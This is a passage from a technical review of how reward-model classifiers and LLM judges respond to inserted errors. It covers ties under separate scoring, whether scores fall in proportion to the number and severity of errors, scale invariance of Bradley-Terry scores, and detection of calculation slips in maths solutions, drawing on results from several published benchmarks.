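The account of the needle test does not specify whether GPT-4o compared the two copies or scored each one separately. A judge that scores each copy separately in whole numbers may give both 8 out of 10. More of these ties on longer answers would look like a loss of accuracy.

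The main part of *Long-form RewardBench* shows how much the testing method matters. Most items have one good answer and three worse ones, none deliberately altered, while the mathematics items have one right and one wrong solution. The judges either scored each answer separately or saw all the answers together and picked the best. When scoring separately, a judge failed an item if any worse answer got the same score as the good one.

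| Judge | All parts, alone | All parts, together | Questions, alone | Questions, together | Mathematics, alone | Mathematics, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.1% | 74.6% | 36.7% | 58.0% | 62.0% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o | 41.1% | 60.9% | 14.2% | 46.5% | 64.0% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.8% | 73.6% | 20.3% | 58.0% | 64.9% | 90.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.7% | 69.2% | 9.3% | 57.1% | 55.7% | 73.4% |
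| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29.2% | 69.0% | 19.0% | 57.1% | 54.6% | 70.3% |

The table omits Claude Opus 4 because its published figures are inconsistent. Its overall score when scoring alone, 58.9%, is lower than its score on every part.

On the question-answering part, four of the five judges did worse alone than the 25% expected from random picking. Ties can explain this even if the judges had no preference for worse answers. If a judge gave each of the four answers a random score from the same three values, the good answer would score higher than the other three only 11% of the time. The paper attributes the low figures to frequent ties but does not report how many there were, so readers can't distinguish ties from wrong rankings in the table. All five judges date from 2024 or the first half of 2025.

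This way of counting favours classifiers, whose scores have many decimal places and almost never tie. A classifier that scores the good answer 0.01 higher than the others succeeds, even if the difference is noise, while a judge that rates them all equally fails. Using the judge's probability of the word "yes" as its score would avoid most ties, but would not make a tiny margin more meaningful.

Besides producing ties, scoring answers one at a time can lead a judge to respond in an unusable format. Selene-1-Mini-Llama-3.1-8B, a small model trained as a judge, did so in 71.2% of its responses when scoring single answers, compared with 7.9% when choosing among several. Its overall results of 25.6% and 57.3% are therefore weak evidence of how often it would tie.

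Two copies of an 8,000-token answer that differ in one sentence seem especially likely to get the same score. A judge can compare the copies directly instead of scoring each one, but it then has to process twice as much text at once.

More text can make a judge much worse at finding errors. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) tested Gemini 3.0 Pro on 180 errors planted in 60 documents. The model found 50% of the errors when it read one document at a time and 60% in small batches, but the sample is too small to confirm that difference. In large batches it found only 2.8% and reported errors that were in none of the documents, including a "telepathic squirrel". Choosing among a few long answers is a smaller task than checking a large batch, so a judge's accuracy may drop less there.

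### Why a classifier might catch late errors best

The researchers suggest that a classifier learns to concentrate on the end of a text because the two texts in a preference pair begin with the same prompt and so differ mostly in their later parts. This could explain why it would concentrate on the answer more than the prompt, but it does not explain why it would concentrate on the end of a long answer more than the beginning, since two answers to the same prompt usually diverge within the first few words.

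Experiments with preference data are also evidence against this explanation. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) trained classifiers with 2 billion parameters on Skywork's 80,000-pair preference dataset, which Skywork had used to train the classifier in the needle test. Accuracy on the original RewardBench was 75.9% both with whole answers and with only the first half of each, and 69.9% with only the first quarter. Nikulkov used the same dataset to train classifiers to predict their final score early. The version with 32 billion parameters picked the better answer 88.9% of the time from the first halves, compared with 93.6% from the whole answers.

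So the early parts of these answers contain most of the information needed to choose between them. But the later parts could contain much of the same information, and a classifier that relied mostly on the end could still fit the training data. The experiments make the proposed cause doubtful, but they don't rule out reliance on the end.

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) divides a reward model's final score among the tokens in proportion to the last token's attention to each. Applying this method to the needle pairs would give a rough indication of whether the classifier gives more weight to late statements. The indication would be rough because, by the model's last layer, each token's representation already contains information from earlier tokens.

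Alternatively, the classifier may detect early errors, but the text that follows weakens their effect on the final score. Less text follows a late error, so more of its penalty may remain.

### Following the score token by token

A classifier's running score at each token depends only on the text so far. Subtracting the previous score from the current one gives the change at token $k$:

$$d_k = r(x, y_{0 \ldots k}) - r(x, y_{0 \ldots k-1})$$

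Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_{0 \ldots k}$ is the answer up to that token. The final score is the first token's score plus the sum of these changes. In the 32-billion-parameter model, Nikulkov's training reduced the average squared change in score between neighbouring tokens from 0.99 to 0.01.

A question about the capital of Italy shows at what point in an answer an error can affect the score. In the answer "It is Rome", the score first falls and then rises sharply at "Rome".

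The answers that add "also known as The Eternal City" and "also known as The City of Love" are identical up to "The", so their scores must be identical up to that point. The first drop after "Rome" occurs even with the true nickname, so the false one cannot have caused it. The drop may reflect a penalty for extra words, or the risk that something false will follow. Even "The City of" could lead to a true statement, because Rome is also known as the City of Seven Hills. The nickname becomes wrong only at "Love", just as "Rome, GA" becomes wrong only at "GA".

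Nikulkov found the same pattern in a short algebra problem. The score stayed high through two correct steps and dropped sharply at the third, which wrongly derived $y = 2$ from $2y = 2$. The score also often jumped at the token that marks the end of an answer, perhaps because more correct or incorrect information could still appear before then.

For the worse answers in the preference data, the gap between the running score and the final score shrank quickly at first and then more slowly. Nikulkov attributes the quick change to wrong information near the beginning and the slow change to missing information. A false statement can lower the score as soon as it appears, but an omission can't be confirmed until the answer ends.

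When the running score is high, it often underestimates the final score. Its training also penalizes sudden changes, which reduces noise but could shrink the drop at a real error.

In the needle test, running scores could show whether the classifier missed an early error or whether the error changed the score at first and the text after it weakened that effect. In the first case, the scores of the two copies would never separate. In the second, they would separate at the inserted statement and converge later. Nikulkov's examples do not show which happens in an answer of 8,000 tokens, because he trained his models on answers of at most 1,024 tokens, about as long as the shortest answers in the needle test.

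## Whether scores fall as errors become more numerous or more serious

Most error-insertion tests put a single mistake into each answer, but real answers often contain several, some far more serious than others. A reward model that penalizes one wrong date may give the same score to an answer with four wrong facts, in which case training would not favour the better answer. Testing whether scores fall in proportion to the damage first requires defining proportion, and reasonable definitions differ.

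### Four meanings of proportion

Suppose an answer about the Danube contains four true claims, and a tester adds four false sentences one at a time. The first, second and fourth false sentences get small details wrong. The third says that the river's water is safe to drink untreated, and the tester counts this error as five times as serious as each of the others.

The weakest definition requires only that scores be monotonic, meaning that they never rise as errors accumulate. A stricter one requires the same drop for every error. A third ties the score to the share of claims that are false. Here that share goes from one in five to two in six, three in seven and four in eight, so each further error lowers the score by less than the one before. The last definition weights errors by severity, so the sentence about drinking water lowers the score five times as much as any other.

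The scores in this table are invented, and each column stands for a different reward model:

| Errors | Monotonic only | Equal drops | Share of true claims | Severity-weighted | Not monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10 | 10.0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 8 | 8.0 | 9 | 7 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 6 | 6.7 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 4 | 5.7 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 2 | 5.0 | 2 | 4 |
| Average drop per error | 1.58 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
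| Kendall's tau | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Pearson correlation | −0.74 | −1.00 | −0.98 | −0.95 | −0.93 |

Kendall's tau is a rank correlation. Five versions of an answer make ten pairs. In the first four columns, the version with more errors has the lower score in all ten pairs, so tau is −1. In the last column, the answer with two errors outscores the answer with one, so nine pairs are in the right order and one is not, and tau is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line.

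Tau is perfect for four reward models that behave very differently. The first takes off six points for one error and almost nothing for the next three, so it detects errors but hardly distinguishes a slightly flawed answer from a bad one. The Pearson correlation reveals that problem, but it also ranks this model below the one that raised its score after a second error. The average drop is the same for a model that takes off equal amounts for each error and one that takes off more for serious errors. A tester therefore needs to report the drop after each added error.

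If the false sentences replaced true ones, the number of claims would stay the same, so the share rule would also lower the score by the same amount for each error in this answer. It would still subtract less for one error in a long answer than for one in a short answer. Developers already use this rule. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) includes the share of supported claims in a training reward, and *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) has a judge calculate the share of sentences that contain an error.

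### Why a percentage drop means nothing for a classifier

A classifier's scores have no natural zero. Take any reward model $r$ and add a constant $c(x)$ to all its scores for a prompt $x$, with a different constant for each prompt if desired:

$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so a constant added to both scores cancels. Two reward models that differ only by such a constant therefore fit preference data equally well.

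If a correct answer scores 5 and a version with one error scores 4, the score drops by 20%. Adding 5 to both scores makes the drop 10 to 9, or 10%. Subtracting 5 instead makes it 0 to −1, which can't be expressed as a percentage of the starting score. In all three cases, the correct answer has a 73% chance of winning the comparison.

The constant usually makes no difference to training either. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) notes that many reinforcement learning algorithms use the difference between an answer's reward and the average reward of its batch. If all the answers in the batch are to the same prompt, the constant raises each score and the average equally, so it cancels again.

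Adding a constant to all the scores, or multiplying them all by a positive number, does not change the ratios between drops, so three errors that lower the score three times as much as one error will still do so. A tester can therefore check whether each added error lowers a classifier's score by the same amount, provided the comparison stays within one prompt. Pooling raw scores from a hundred prompts into one correlation would mix the effect of the errors with each prompt's arbitrary constant.

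To compare drops across prompts or reward models, a tester can divide them by the spread of scores on the same prompt:

$$D_k = \frac{r(x, y_0) - r(x, y_k)}{\sigma_x}$$

Here $y_0$ is the correct answer, $y_k$ is the version with $k$ errors, and $\sigma_x$ is the standard deviation of the reward model's scores for a set of ordinary answers to the prompt. Suppose an error lowers one reward model's score from 4.5 to 4.1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and lowers another's from 21 to 19, with a standard deviation of 4. The second drop is five times as large in raw points, but it is half a standard deviation, compared with two for the first.

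The meaning of $D_k$ depends on the choice of ordinary answers. If they come from the language model in training, $D_k$ shows how far an error would move an answer relative to the others it would be compared with in training. If they are all equally good, it shows whether the drop stands out from score differences that have nothing to do with quality. *Discretizing Reward Models* calls such differences oversensitivity and argues that high agreement with human preferences can hide them. In either case, the standard deviation can be tiny when the answers are nearly identical, which makes even a trivial drop look large. Testers should therefore use the same answers for every reward model and report the standard deviation as well.

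Without this step, results such as those in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) are hard to interpret. That paper compares ordinary Bradley-Terry training with a method that learns from graded preferences. The new method reduced the number of wrongly ranked pairs from 433 to 282. The average margin by which the wrong answer won fell much more, from 3.83 to 0.50. Unlike the count, the margin depends on the scale of the scores. If the new method also compressed the scores of correctly ranked pairs, part of the fall in the margin is only a change of units.

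Even standardized drops in score may not reflect how serious an error is. The difference between two Bradley-Terry scores represents how reliably annotators chose one answer over the other, not how much better it was. If 95% of annotators rejected an answer with a misspelled name and only 55% rejected one with a wrong drug dose, the misspelling would lower the score by 2.9 points and the wrong dose by 0.2.

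### When one error is enough

Scores shouldn't always fall by the same amount for each error. If a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a child and the answer gives ten times the safe dose, nothing else it says can make up for that. It should get the lowest score whether or not it also gets the drug's brand names wrong. The same applies to a program that deletes the user's files or a proof whose first step is false.

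Other answers consist of many separate claims, so it makes sense to lower the score gradually. If the banking chapter of a long report on a country's economy has two wrong figures, a reader can still use the chapter on farming. Neither treatment suits every prompt, so a reward model would have to judge which errors undermine the rest of the answer.

Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores, so if the candidates differ only in their number of equally serious errors, it is enough for the score to fall with each added error. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the differences between scores. If every answer that the language model produces has at least one error, a reward model that reacts only to the first error will give them all nearly the same score. Razin and colleagues proved that training is slow in that situation. It is therefore useful for a reward model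 to score some flawed answers higher than others, even if users would reject all of them.

It may matter less whether scores fall in exact proportion to the number or seriousness of errors. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some departures from the true reward are harmless to reinforcement learning and some even help it. The paper uses a measure of accuracy that weights each ranking mistake by its expected harm to training. This measure usually predicted the trained model's quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with quality was sometimes still weak.

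### Early tests that counted errors

Tests of how scores change as errors increase predate today's reward models. In *GO FIGURE*, Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) inserted one, two or three errors into summaries of news articles and conversations, then calculated the correlation between the number of errors and the average score from each of ten automatic metrics.

Some metrics rose as errors were added, when they should have fallen. One set of one-sentence news summaries had an average score of 10.61 on ROUGE-1, which counts the words that a summary shares with its source. The average rose to 10.76 with one error that did not involve names, 10.86 with two such errors and 10.92 with three.

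Metrics with the same correlation can drop by different amounts. FEQA and BERTScore, two of the better metrics, both had a correlation of −1.00 when the errors involved names. FEQA generates questions from the summary and checks whether the source gives the same answers. BERTScore compares the wording of the two texts using a language model's internal representations. Gabriel and colleagues also scored unrelated summaries, which provide a lower end for each scale. Three errors moved FEQA 45% of the way from the original summary's score to the unrelated one's, but BERTScore only 15%. Measuring a drop between two fixed points also avoids the problem of the arbitrary zero.

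The correlations were much weaker for natural errors. In two sets of summaries written by language models, FEQA's correlation with the number of errors was 0.04 and −0.03, and BERTScore's was −0.17 and 0.03. This is partly because the earlier correlations used average scores, which remove most of the variation between summaries, while these used individual scores. Correlations near −1 from a few averages are therefore weak evidence that a metric can grade a single answer.

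### Checking claims one by one

In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) used a finer scale to compare language model judges with methods that check each claim. They first published these experiments in 2025, so the models are from 2024 and early 2025.

The researchers took 100 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a paragraph-length answer. A language model paraphrased each answer, and a program marked the names, numbers and other facts in it, leaving out any that overlapped with the question. A language model ranked the remaining facts by importance, and the program kept the top 80% and divided them into four groups, each mixing more and less important facts. Another language model then altered one group at a time, keeping the earlier changes, to produce five versions of each answer, from fully correct to mostly wrong. Gatti Pinheiro, one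 of the researchers, says in a summary of the work that 80% of the facts had changed by the last version.

The judges were given a correct reference answer and scored each version from 1 to 5. The other methods split the answer into claims and checked each one against the reference. One came from RAGAS, a toolkit for evaluating AI systems that answer questions from documents. The researchers also built a method that takes less compute, in which a language model splits the text and a small specialized model checks whether the reference supports each claim.

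| Method | Model | Pearson correlation | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Llama 3.3, 70B | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| Judge | Phi-4, 14B | −0.74 | −0.81 |
| Judge | Mistral Small 3.1, 24B | −0.71 | −0.76 |
| Judge | Gemma 3, 4B | −0.63 | −0.79 |
| Judge | Qwen2.5, 7B | −0.63 | −0.72 |
| Judge | Prometheus 2, 7B | −0.62 | −0.70 |
| RAGAS | GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Claim checker | Llama 3.3, 70B | −0.83 | −0.94 |
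| Claim checker | Gemma 3, 12B | −0.82 | −0.96 |

Llama 3.3 did better as part of a claim checker than as a judge, so the method matters as well as the model. The average RAGAS score fell steadily from 1 to about 0.2, close to the share of facts that were still correct (20%). Prometheus 2's scores changed much less, and they tended to be too low for correct answers and too high for wrong ones.

The tau values are further from zero than the Pearson correlations, which is unusual when both come from the same pool of scores. Tau was probably calculated separately for each question. If so, differences in a judge's baseline scores between questions would weaken the Pearson correlation but not tau.

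The test's design also favours claim checkers. Each step makes a similar share of the facts false, and a claim checker reports the share of claims that the reference supports, so its scores should fall in a roughly straight line. A judge that gives more weight to serious errors would depart from that line for good reason. The judges' scoring guide, which Gharsallah and colleagues printed in the 2025 version, isn't linear either. It gives a 3 for some inaccuracies, a 2 for multiple inaccuracies and a 1 for an answer that is mostly wrong. A judge that followed it exactly could give the five versions scores of 5, 3, 2, 2 and 1.

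The published examples show that errors can become more numerous without becoming much more serious. One question is which country the United States won its independence from. The first three altered versions change the date of the Declaration of Independence and other details, but still say that the colonies left British rule. Only the last changes "British" to "Spanish". A score weighted by severity should barely fall until that version and then drop sharply. Another question is who breaks a tie in the US Senate. All five versions correctly name the vice president, even after most of the other facts have changed.

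Some of the edits are not clear errors, such as changing "264 times" to "approximately 264 times" in the Senate answer. Others are easy to spot because the answer contradicts itself. One answer names Henry Bishop as the composer of a song, then says in the next sentence that Foster composed it. Two evaluators compared the automatic versions with a human expert's, without knowing which were which, and most comparisons ended in a tie. This suggests that the program matched the intended level of error about as well as the expert did, but it doesn't show that the levels are evenly spaced.

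### Minor and major errors

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) varied the number and severity of errors. GPT-4 answered 40 general questions in twelve ways, and the researchers checked and corrected the answers by hand. Some answers had one minor factual error, some about three minor ones, and some about three major ones. Others had language mistakes instead, and each kind came in a long and a short version.

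Judges compared the answers in pairs, and Wu and Aji converted the results into Elo ratings. Like classifier scores, Elo ratings have an arbitrary zero, so only the differences between them matter. A lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of being preferred.

| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, no errors | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Long, one minor error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
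| Long, about three minor errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Long, about three major errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Long, grammatical mistakes only | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |
| Short, no errors | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |

For the long answers, every group's ratings fell as the factual errors became more numerous and then more serious. GPT-4's ratings fell the most, and imply that the correct answer would beat the one with a single minor error 60% of the time and the one with three major errors 97% of the time. For the crowd workers, these figures are 52% and 59%. The crowd workers gave almost the same rating to the answer with three major errors as to the one with three minor errors.

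Three minor errors lowered the score 2.5 times as much as one when Claude-1 was the judge, 3.5 times for the crowd workers, 4.1 times for GPT-4 and 5.5 times for the experts. The ratio would be 3 if every minor error lowered the score equally. These ratios are rough because a single minor error lowers the score only slightly, and the experts judged only 200 pairs. GPT-4 also wrote each answer separately, so the answer with three minor errors was not the one-error answer with two more errors added.

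The table also shows how the judges weighed factual errors against other faults. GPT-4 rated a factually correct answer with bad grammar 90 points below an answer with three major factual errors. Claude-1 also preferred the answer with factual errors, while the experts rated the ungrammatical answer 216 points higher. GPT-4 also preferred a long answer with three minor errors to a short correct one, and the crowd workers preferred even a long answer with three major errors to the short correct one. These judges responded to severity when other things were equal, but gave it too little weight relative to language and length.

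The major errors were also easy to spot. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Another answer on the same topic contained minor errors, including advice to sleep for ten hours, which a judge might reasonably accept.

Crowd workers' ratings of short answers did not fall consistently as errors increased, since one minor error raised the rating from 970 to 1002. An error's share of the answer doesn't fully explain GPT-4's ratings. The first minor error lowered the rating more in a short answer (108 points) than in a long one (67), as expected if a larger share means a larger penalty. But going from one minor error to three lowered it less in short answers (137 points) than in long ones (209).

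Both language models are now many generations old. When Wu and Aji had the judges rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, GPT-4 became much better at recognizing factual errors, but the crowd workers did not.

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026), a newer test, varies the strength of corruption but doesn't report the effect. It uses a program to alter numbers and remove names at two strengths, 0.3 and 0.6, along with other edits such as cutting off the end of an answer. A small Qwen2.5 judge compared each damaged answer with the original in English, Hindi, Arabic and Swahili. The judge preferred the original between 66% and 84% of the time, depending on the language, but these figures combine both strengths and all the edits. Even separate figures would show only whether stronger corruption is easier to detect. Testing whether the judge can grade damage would require having it compare the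 weaker corruption with the stronger one, using many more than the current ten answers per language.

### Scales for severity

Testing whether a score reflects severity requires an independent measure of severity. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) rated answers from 21 language models on a scale from 0 to 4, in half-point steps. An imprecise statement that preserves the gist gets 0.5 or 1, a moderate error 1.5 or 2, and a substantial error that would mislead a typical reader 2.5 or 3. Invented information stated confidently gets 3.5 or 4.

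The top of this scale is defined by the kind of error as much as by its consequences. An invented middle name for a minor poet could get a 4, while a slightly wrong dose for a real drug might get a 2, although it could do far more harm. Severity also depends on why the person is asking, which the scale leaves out.

Three expert raters scored 519 answers. The reliability of a single rater's score was 0.66, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and averaging the three raised it to 0.85. For single language model judges, it was 0.37. In a manual check, about a third of the judges' ratings of 2 were too high, compared with 14% of the human raters' 2s. At the upper end of the scale, the judges also gave severe errors more similar scores than the human raters did.

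Wang found that DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both made errors in 58.6% of answers, but their proportions of mild and severe errors were very different. Counting errors would not show this difference. However, Wang's summary measure of severity depends heavily on the number of possible ratings. When the nine ratings were reduced to seven, the new ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.43 with the original ranking, and with five ratings the correlation was 0.16. The scale is better suited to describing large groups of errors than to deciding how many points to deduct for a single error.

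### Small differences and compressed scores

A judge may recognize a large difference in quality but miss a small one. The Korean tests of 2024 suggested this, because the judges found most falsified paragraphs but almost no falsified words. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) measured it directly in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*. Dark current is the small current that a light sensor produces in complete darkness, and the equivalent for a judge is a preference between two identical answers.

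One of their experiments used ten tasks with five requirements each. Every step up a ladder of answers met one more requirement and kept all the earlier ones, so the better answer in each pair was never in doubt. The steps therefore removed omissions rather than errors. The judges compared answers from one to five steps apart, and a tie counted as a failure:

| Judge | Better answer chosen, one step apart | Better answer chosen, five steps apart |
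|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 94% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 100% |

Qwen2.5-14B had a perfect score at identifying the better answer, but it rarely recognized when two answers were equally good. In a control where both answers met the same requirements in different words, it picked a winner 99% of the time, often because of the order in which it saw them. Qwen2.5-32B picked a winner in only 26% of such comparisons. A stricter prompt reduced this to zero, but the judge then recognized a one-step difference only half the time, because it declared ties instead. A similar prompt reduced its success rate on 102 ordinary pairs from RewardBench 2 from 82% to 59%. Making a judge ignore meaningless differences can therefore make it ignore small real ones too. The ladder experiment was exploratory, and ten tasks are too few to estimate rates precisely.

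Newer judges are also worse at grading than at detection. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges including GPT-5.5 on records of AI agents using a computer. The best judge was right about 90% of the time on whether the agent had succeeded, but scored only in the low sixties when grading how well it had done the task. The judges ranked the records more accurately than they graded them, so their scores could put the records in the right order but still drop by the wrong amount as the agent's work got worse.

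Scores may fall too little as answers get worse because judges use only part of the scale. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models score 977 Portuguese school essays from 0 to 1000. On average, the models scored the weakest fifth of the essays 62 points above the human marks and the strongest fifth 216 points below them. If scores for answers with inserted errors were compressed in the same way, a strong answer would lose too few points as it became worse.

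But this pattern can also arise by chance. An essay that a human marker happens to grade too harshly is more likely to land in the weakest fifth, and any other marker will then seem generous. For four sets of English essays marked by two people, Sunkavalli used one person's marks to sort the essays and the other's to measure the models' errors. The compression remained in two sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the other. It is therefore a real problem on some tasks, but testers cannot assume it occurs on all of them.

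A written scoring guide sets a zero point for a judge's scale, which a classifier's scale lacks, but different judges still apply the guide very differently. In the Portuguese test, the average marks of the harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points, although all twelve models' marks correlated similarly with the human marks (0.47 to 0.56). A fixed difference like this doesn't affect one judge's comparison of two answers, but it matters when a tester reports that an error lowered one judge's score by 20% and another's by 10%.

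### The missing test of classifiers

Almost all the published evidence on whether scores fall in proportion to the number or seriousness of errors comes from generative judges and from metrics designed to check facts. No published test appears to add errors to an answer one at a time and report how a classifier's score changes. The classifier examples from Nikulkov and the pairs in *Long-form RewardBench* each involve only one error.

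The closest evidence comes from reward models that judge the quality of recorded speech. *From Scores to Preferences* (2025) found that even the best single-score model it tested misranked at least 40% of the pairs that human listeners had rated almost equally. Misrankings became much less frequent as the gap in human ratings grew. However, human ratings are least reliable when they are close, so some of the apparent mistakes may come from the ratings rather than the models. Reward models for text could similarly fail to penalize a response with one error more often than a response with five.

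A direct test would take little compute, since Gharsallah and colleagues have released their data and a classifier could score all 500 answers in minutes. The tester would divide each drop in score by the spread of scores on the same question and report the result for every step. A second set of answers, with the same number of harmless edits, would serve as a control, which Gharsallah and colleagues recommend adding.

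Some edits fail to make a fact false, so the tester should also count the facts that actually became false at each step. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) did this for damaged scoring guides, comparing each measure of their quality with the share of the guide that the edits had actually corrupted. Some measures fell steadily as the damage increased, while others detected damage but estimated its extent poorly.

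## Calculation slips and logical flaws when the whole answer gets one score

A mathematics solution can have errors in its working, its final answer or both. On RM-Bench, classifiers from 2024 often scored a wrong solution above a correct one, but those results do not separate the kinds of mistake. A reward model that gives the whole solution one score can detect some mistakes from two numbers that disagree, but it has to redo the calculation to detect others.

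### A wrong step, a wrong answer, or both

Suppose two adults and three children visit a museum where adult tickets cost £14 and child tickets £9. An error in the calculation of the total can take several forms:

| Version | Working | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 × 14 = 28, 3 × 9 = 27, 28 + 27 = 55 | £55 |
| Wrong step, right answer | 2 × 14 = 26, 3 × 9 = 27, 28 + 27 = 55 | £55 |
| Right working, wrong answer | 2 × 14 = 28, 3 × 9 = 27, 28 + 27 = 55 | £53 |
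| Error carried through | 2 × 14 = 26, 3 × 9 = 27, 26 + 27 = 53 | £53 |

When only a step or only the answer is wrong, the solution contradicts itself. The 26 becomes 28 two steps later, or the working gives 55 but the final answer is 53. A reader can spot either contradiction without doing any arithmetic. When the solution carries the error through, each line agrees with the one before it, and the reader has to redo 2 × 14 to find the mistake. If the error were a misreading of the child's price as £8, all the arithmetic would be right, and the reader would have to check the solution against the question to find it.

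A reward model could also solve the problem itself and compare answers. It would then reject both solutions that end in £53 but accept the one with the wrong step. It would also accept a solution in which two slips cancel out, such as 26 + 29 = 55. The errors a reward model misses can therefore indicate how it checks solutions.

### Removing or changing the question

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested whether reward models compare a solution with its question. They kept the solution the same but removed the question, swapped it for another, or replaced its numbers with random ones. The reward models date from 2024 and estimate the probability that a solution is correct. One scored the solution as a whole, but most were process reward models, and for these the researchers used the score at the last step.

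With a small process reward model, removing the question changed the scores least, and random numbers changed them most, especially on school problems. The researchers conclude that reward models check whether a solution is coherent rather than whether it solves the problem. But the effect of the random numbers suggests that the model does use the question when it has one. If adult tickets cost £20, the old solution is wrong, and a good checker should change its score a lot. (The researchers measured only the size of each change, so the scores did not necessarily fall.)

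In a second test, a small Llama model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a reward model picked one. The table gives the average share of correct picks across four sets of mathematics problems:

| What the reward model received | Whole-solution scorer | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| Question and solution | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| Solution without the question | 32.2% | 31.1% |
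| Question and second half of the solution | 32.2% | 30.8% |
| Question and first half of the solution | 32.6% | 29.7% |
| Solution with a different question | 24.0% | 23.2% |

The whole-solution scorer kept about 70% of its benefit when it wasn't shown the question. This is not necessarily a fault, since a wrong sum or a contradiction between two lines can be detected without the question. Some of the lost benefit may come from solutions that misread the question, because no model could detect a misreading without seeing the question. The scorer also kept most of its benefit without the second half of the solution, where the final answer normally appears, so it was not relying on the answer alone.

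The low scores with a different question are not evidence of a weakness, because all eight solutions are wrong for the new question. Even a perfect checker would have no basis for scoring the one that solves the original problem above the others.

### The same solutions with different errors

The audit by Taşaltı and colleagues separates errors in the working from errors in the answer. It concerns CoT-Pass@k, a measure of reasoning ability that counts a solution only if its final answer is right and a judge approves the reasoning. The judge's instructions tell it to look for calculation and logic errors even when the answer is correct. Each judge gave three verdicts on every version of the 720 solutions, and the majority decided. These are the shares that the judges did not approve:

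| Version | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 7.1% | 2.2% | 9.9% |
| One number in the working changed | 6.9% | 1.8% | 8.1% |
| Last quarter of the working deleted | 14.9% | 7.9% | 13.3% |
| Only the final answer changed | 81.9% | 65.7% | 29.4% |
| Wrong answer repeated in the working | 75.4% | 45.8% | 38.2% |

R1-distill, an 8-billion-parameter model, is the judge that the inventors of CoT-Pass@k used. It approved most solutions with wrong answers.

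For V4-Flash and Qwen3.6, the data rule out an effect larger than about 1.5 percentage points from changing a number in the working. Some of these edits may have been harmless, such as a wrong digit in a side calculation, and the researchers did not check by hand whether later steps used the altered number. The solutions came from models that think at length before answering, and the typical solution had 12,000 to 24,000 tokens on four of the five problem sets. But the judges also missed these errors in the Portuguese school exams, where the typical solution had only 3,700 tokens.

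In the museum solution, the version that repeats the wrong answer in the working would contain the line "28 + 27 = 53", which a judge could catch by redoing one sum. An error made in an early step and carried through the later ones might be harder to find.

The size of the error also mattered in this version. Qwen3.6 approved 71% of the solutions whose repeated wrong answer was within 1% of the correct one, but only 26% of those where it was more than double the correct one. For V4-Flash, the figures were 34% and 9%. A judge that solved the problem and compared answers exactly would reject 797 as readily as 1,600 when the correct answer was 796, so these judges may partly rely on whether the answer looks plausible. When only the final answer changed, and so contradicted the working, the size of the change made little difference.

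Judges reject some solutions that reach the right answer. Qwen3.6 approved 94.8% of correctly answered solutions from recent models, but only 61.6% of those from the older Qwen2.5 family. The older models' natural errors may be larger than one altered digit, although the audit does not establish that the rejected solutions were flawed.

Judges also catch more when an edit makes a whole step illogical. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 solutions in which people had approved every step and had a language model rewrite one step so that it no longer followed from the previous one. All other steps, including the final one, stayed the same. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini reported an error in 88% to 94% of the altered solutions, but also in 40% to 55% of the unaltered ones, so the rewritten step raised the rate by only 34 to 54 points. That is still a far larger increase than altered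 numbers produced in the other audit. However, the solutions here were much shorter, with a median of 13 steps, and the judges were asked to locate an inconsistent step rather than give a verdict on the whole solution.

### A small error against a harmless prefix

*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) compares the effect of an error with that of a harmless change. Its reward is the probability that the judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, assigns to having written an answer itself. Although the judge is not asked about correctness, training a small Qwen model with this reward raised its accuracy on school mathematics from 55.7% to 68.8%, almost the same as when the reward came from asking the judge whether each answer was correct (68.9%).

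To find out why, the researchers took 100 correct answers in each of four subjects and made four versions of each. Two were correct and two had a minimal error, and one of each pair began with a harmless label such as "Candidate response". The effect of the error is the average fall in the logarithm of the probability:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\ln\frac{p(\text{correct})}{p(\text{wrong})} + \ln\frac{p(\text{label + correct})}{p(\text{label + wrong})}\right]$$

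The effect of the label is the average change when it is added, ignoring whether the change is up or down:

| Subject | Effect of error | Effect of label | Correct version scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions | 1.25 | 0.67 | 91.5% |
| School mathematics | 2.51 | 0.78 | 98.0% |
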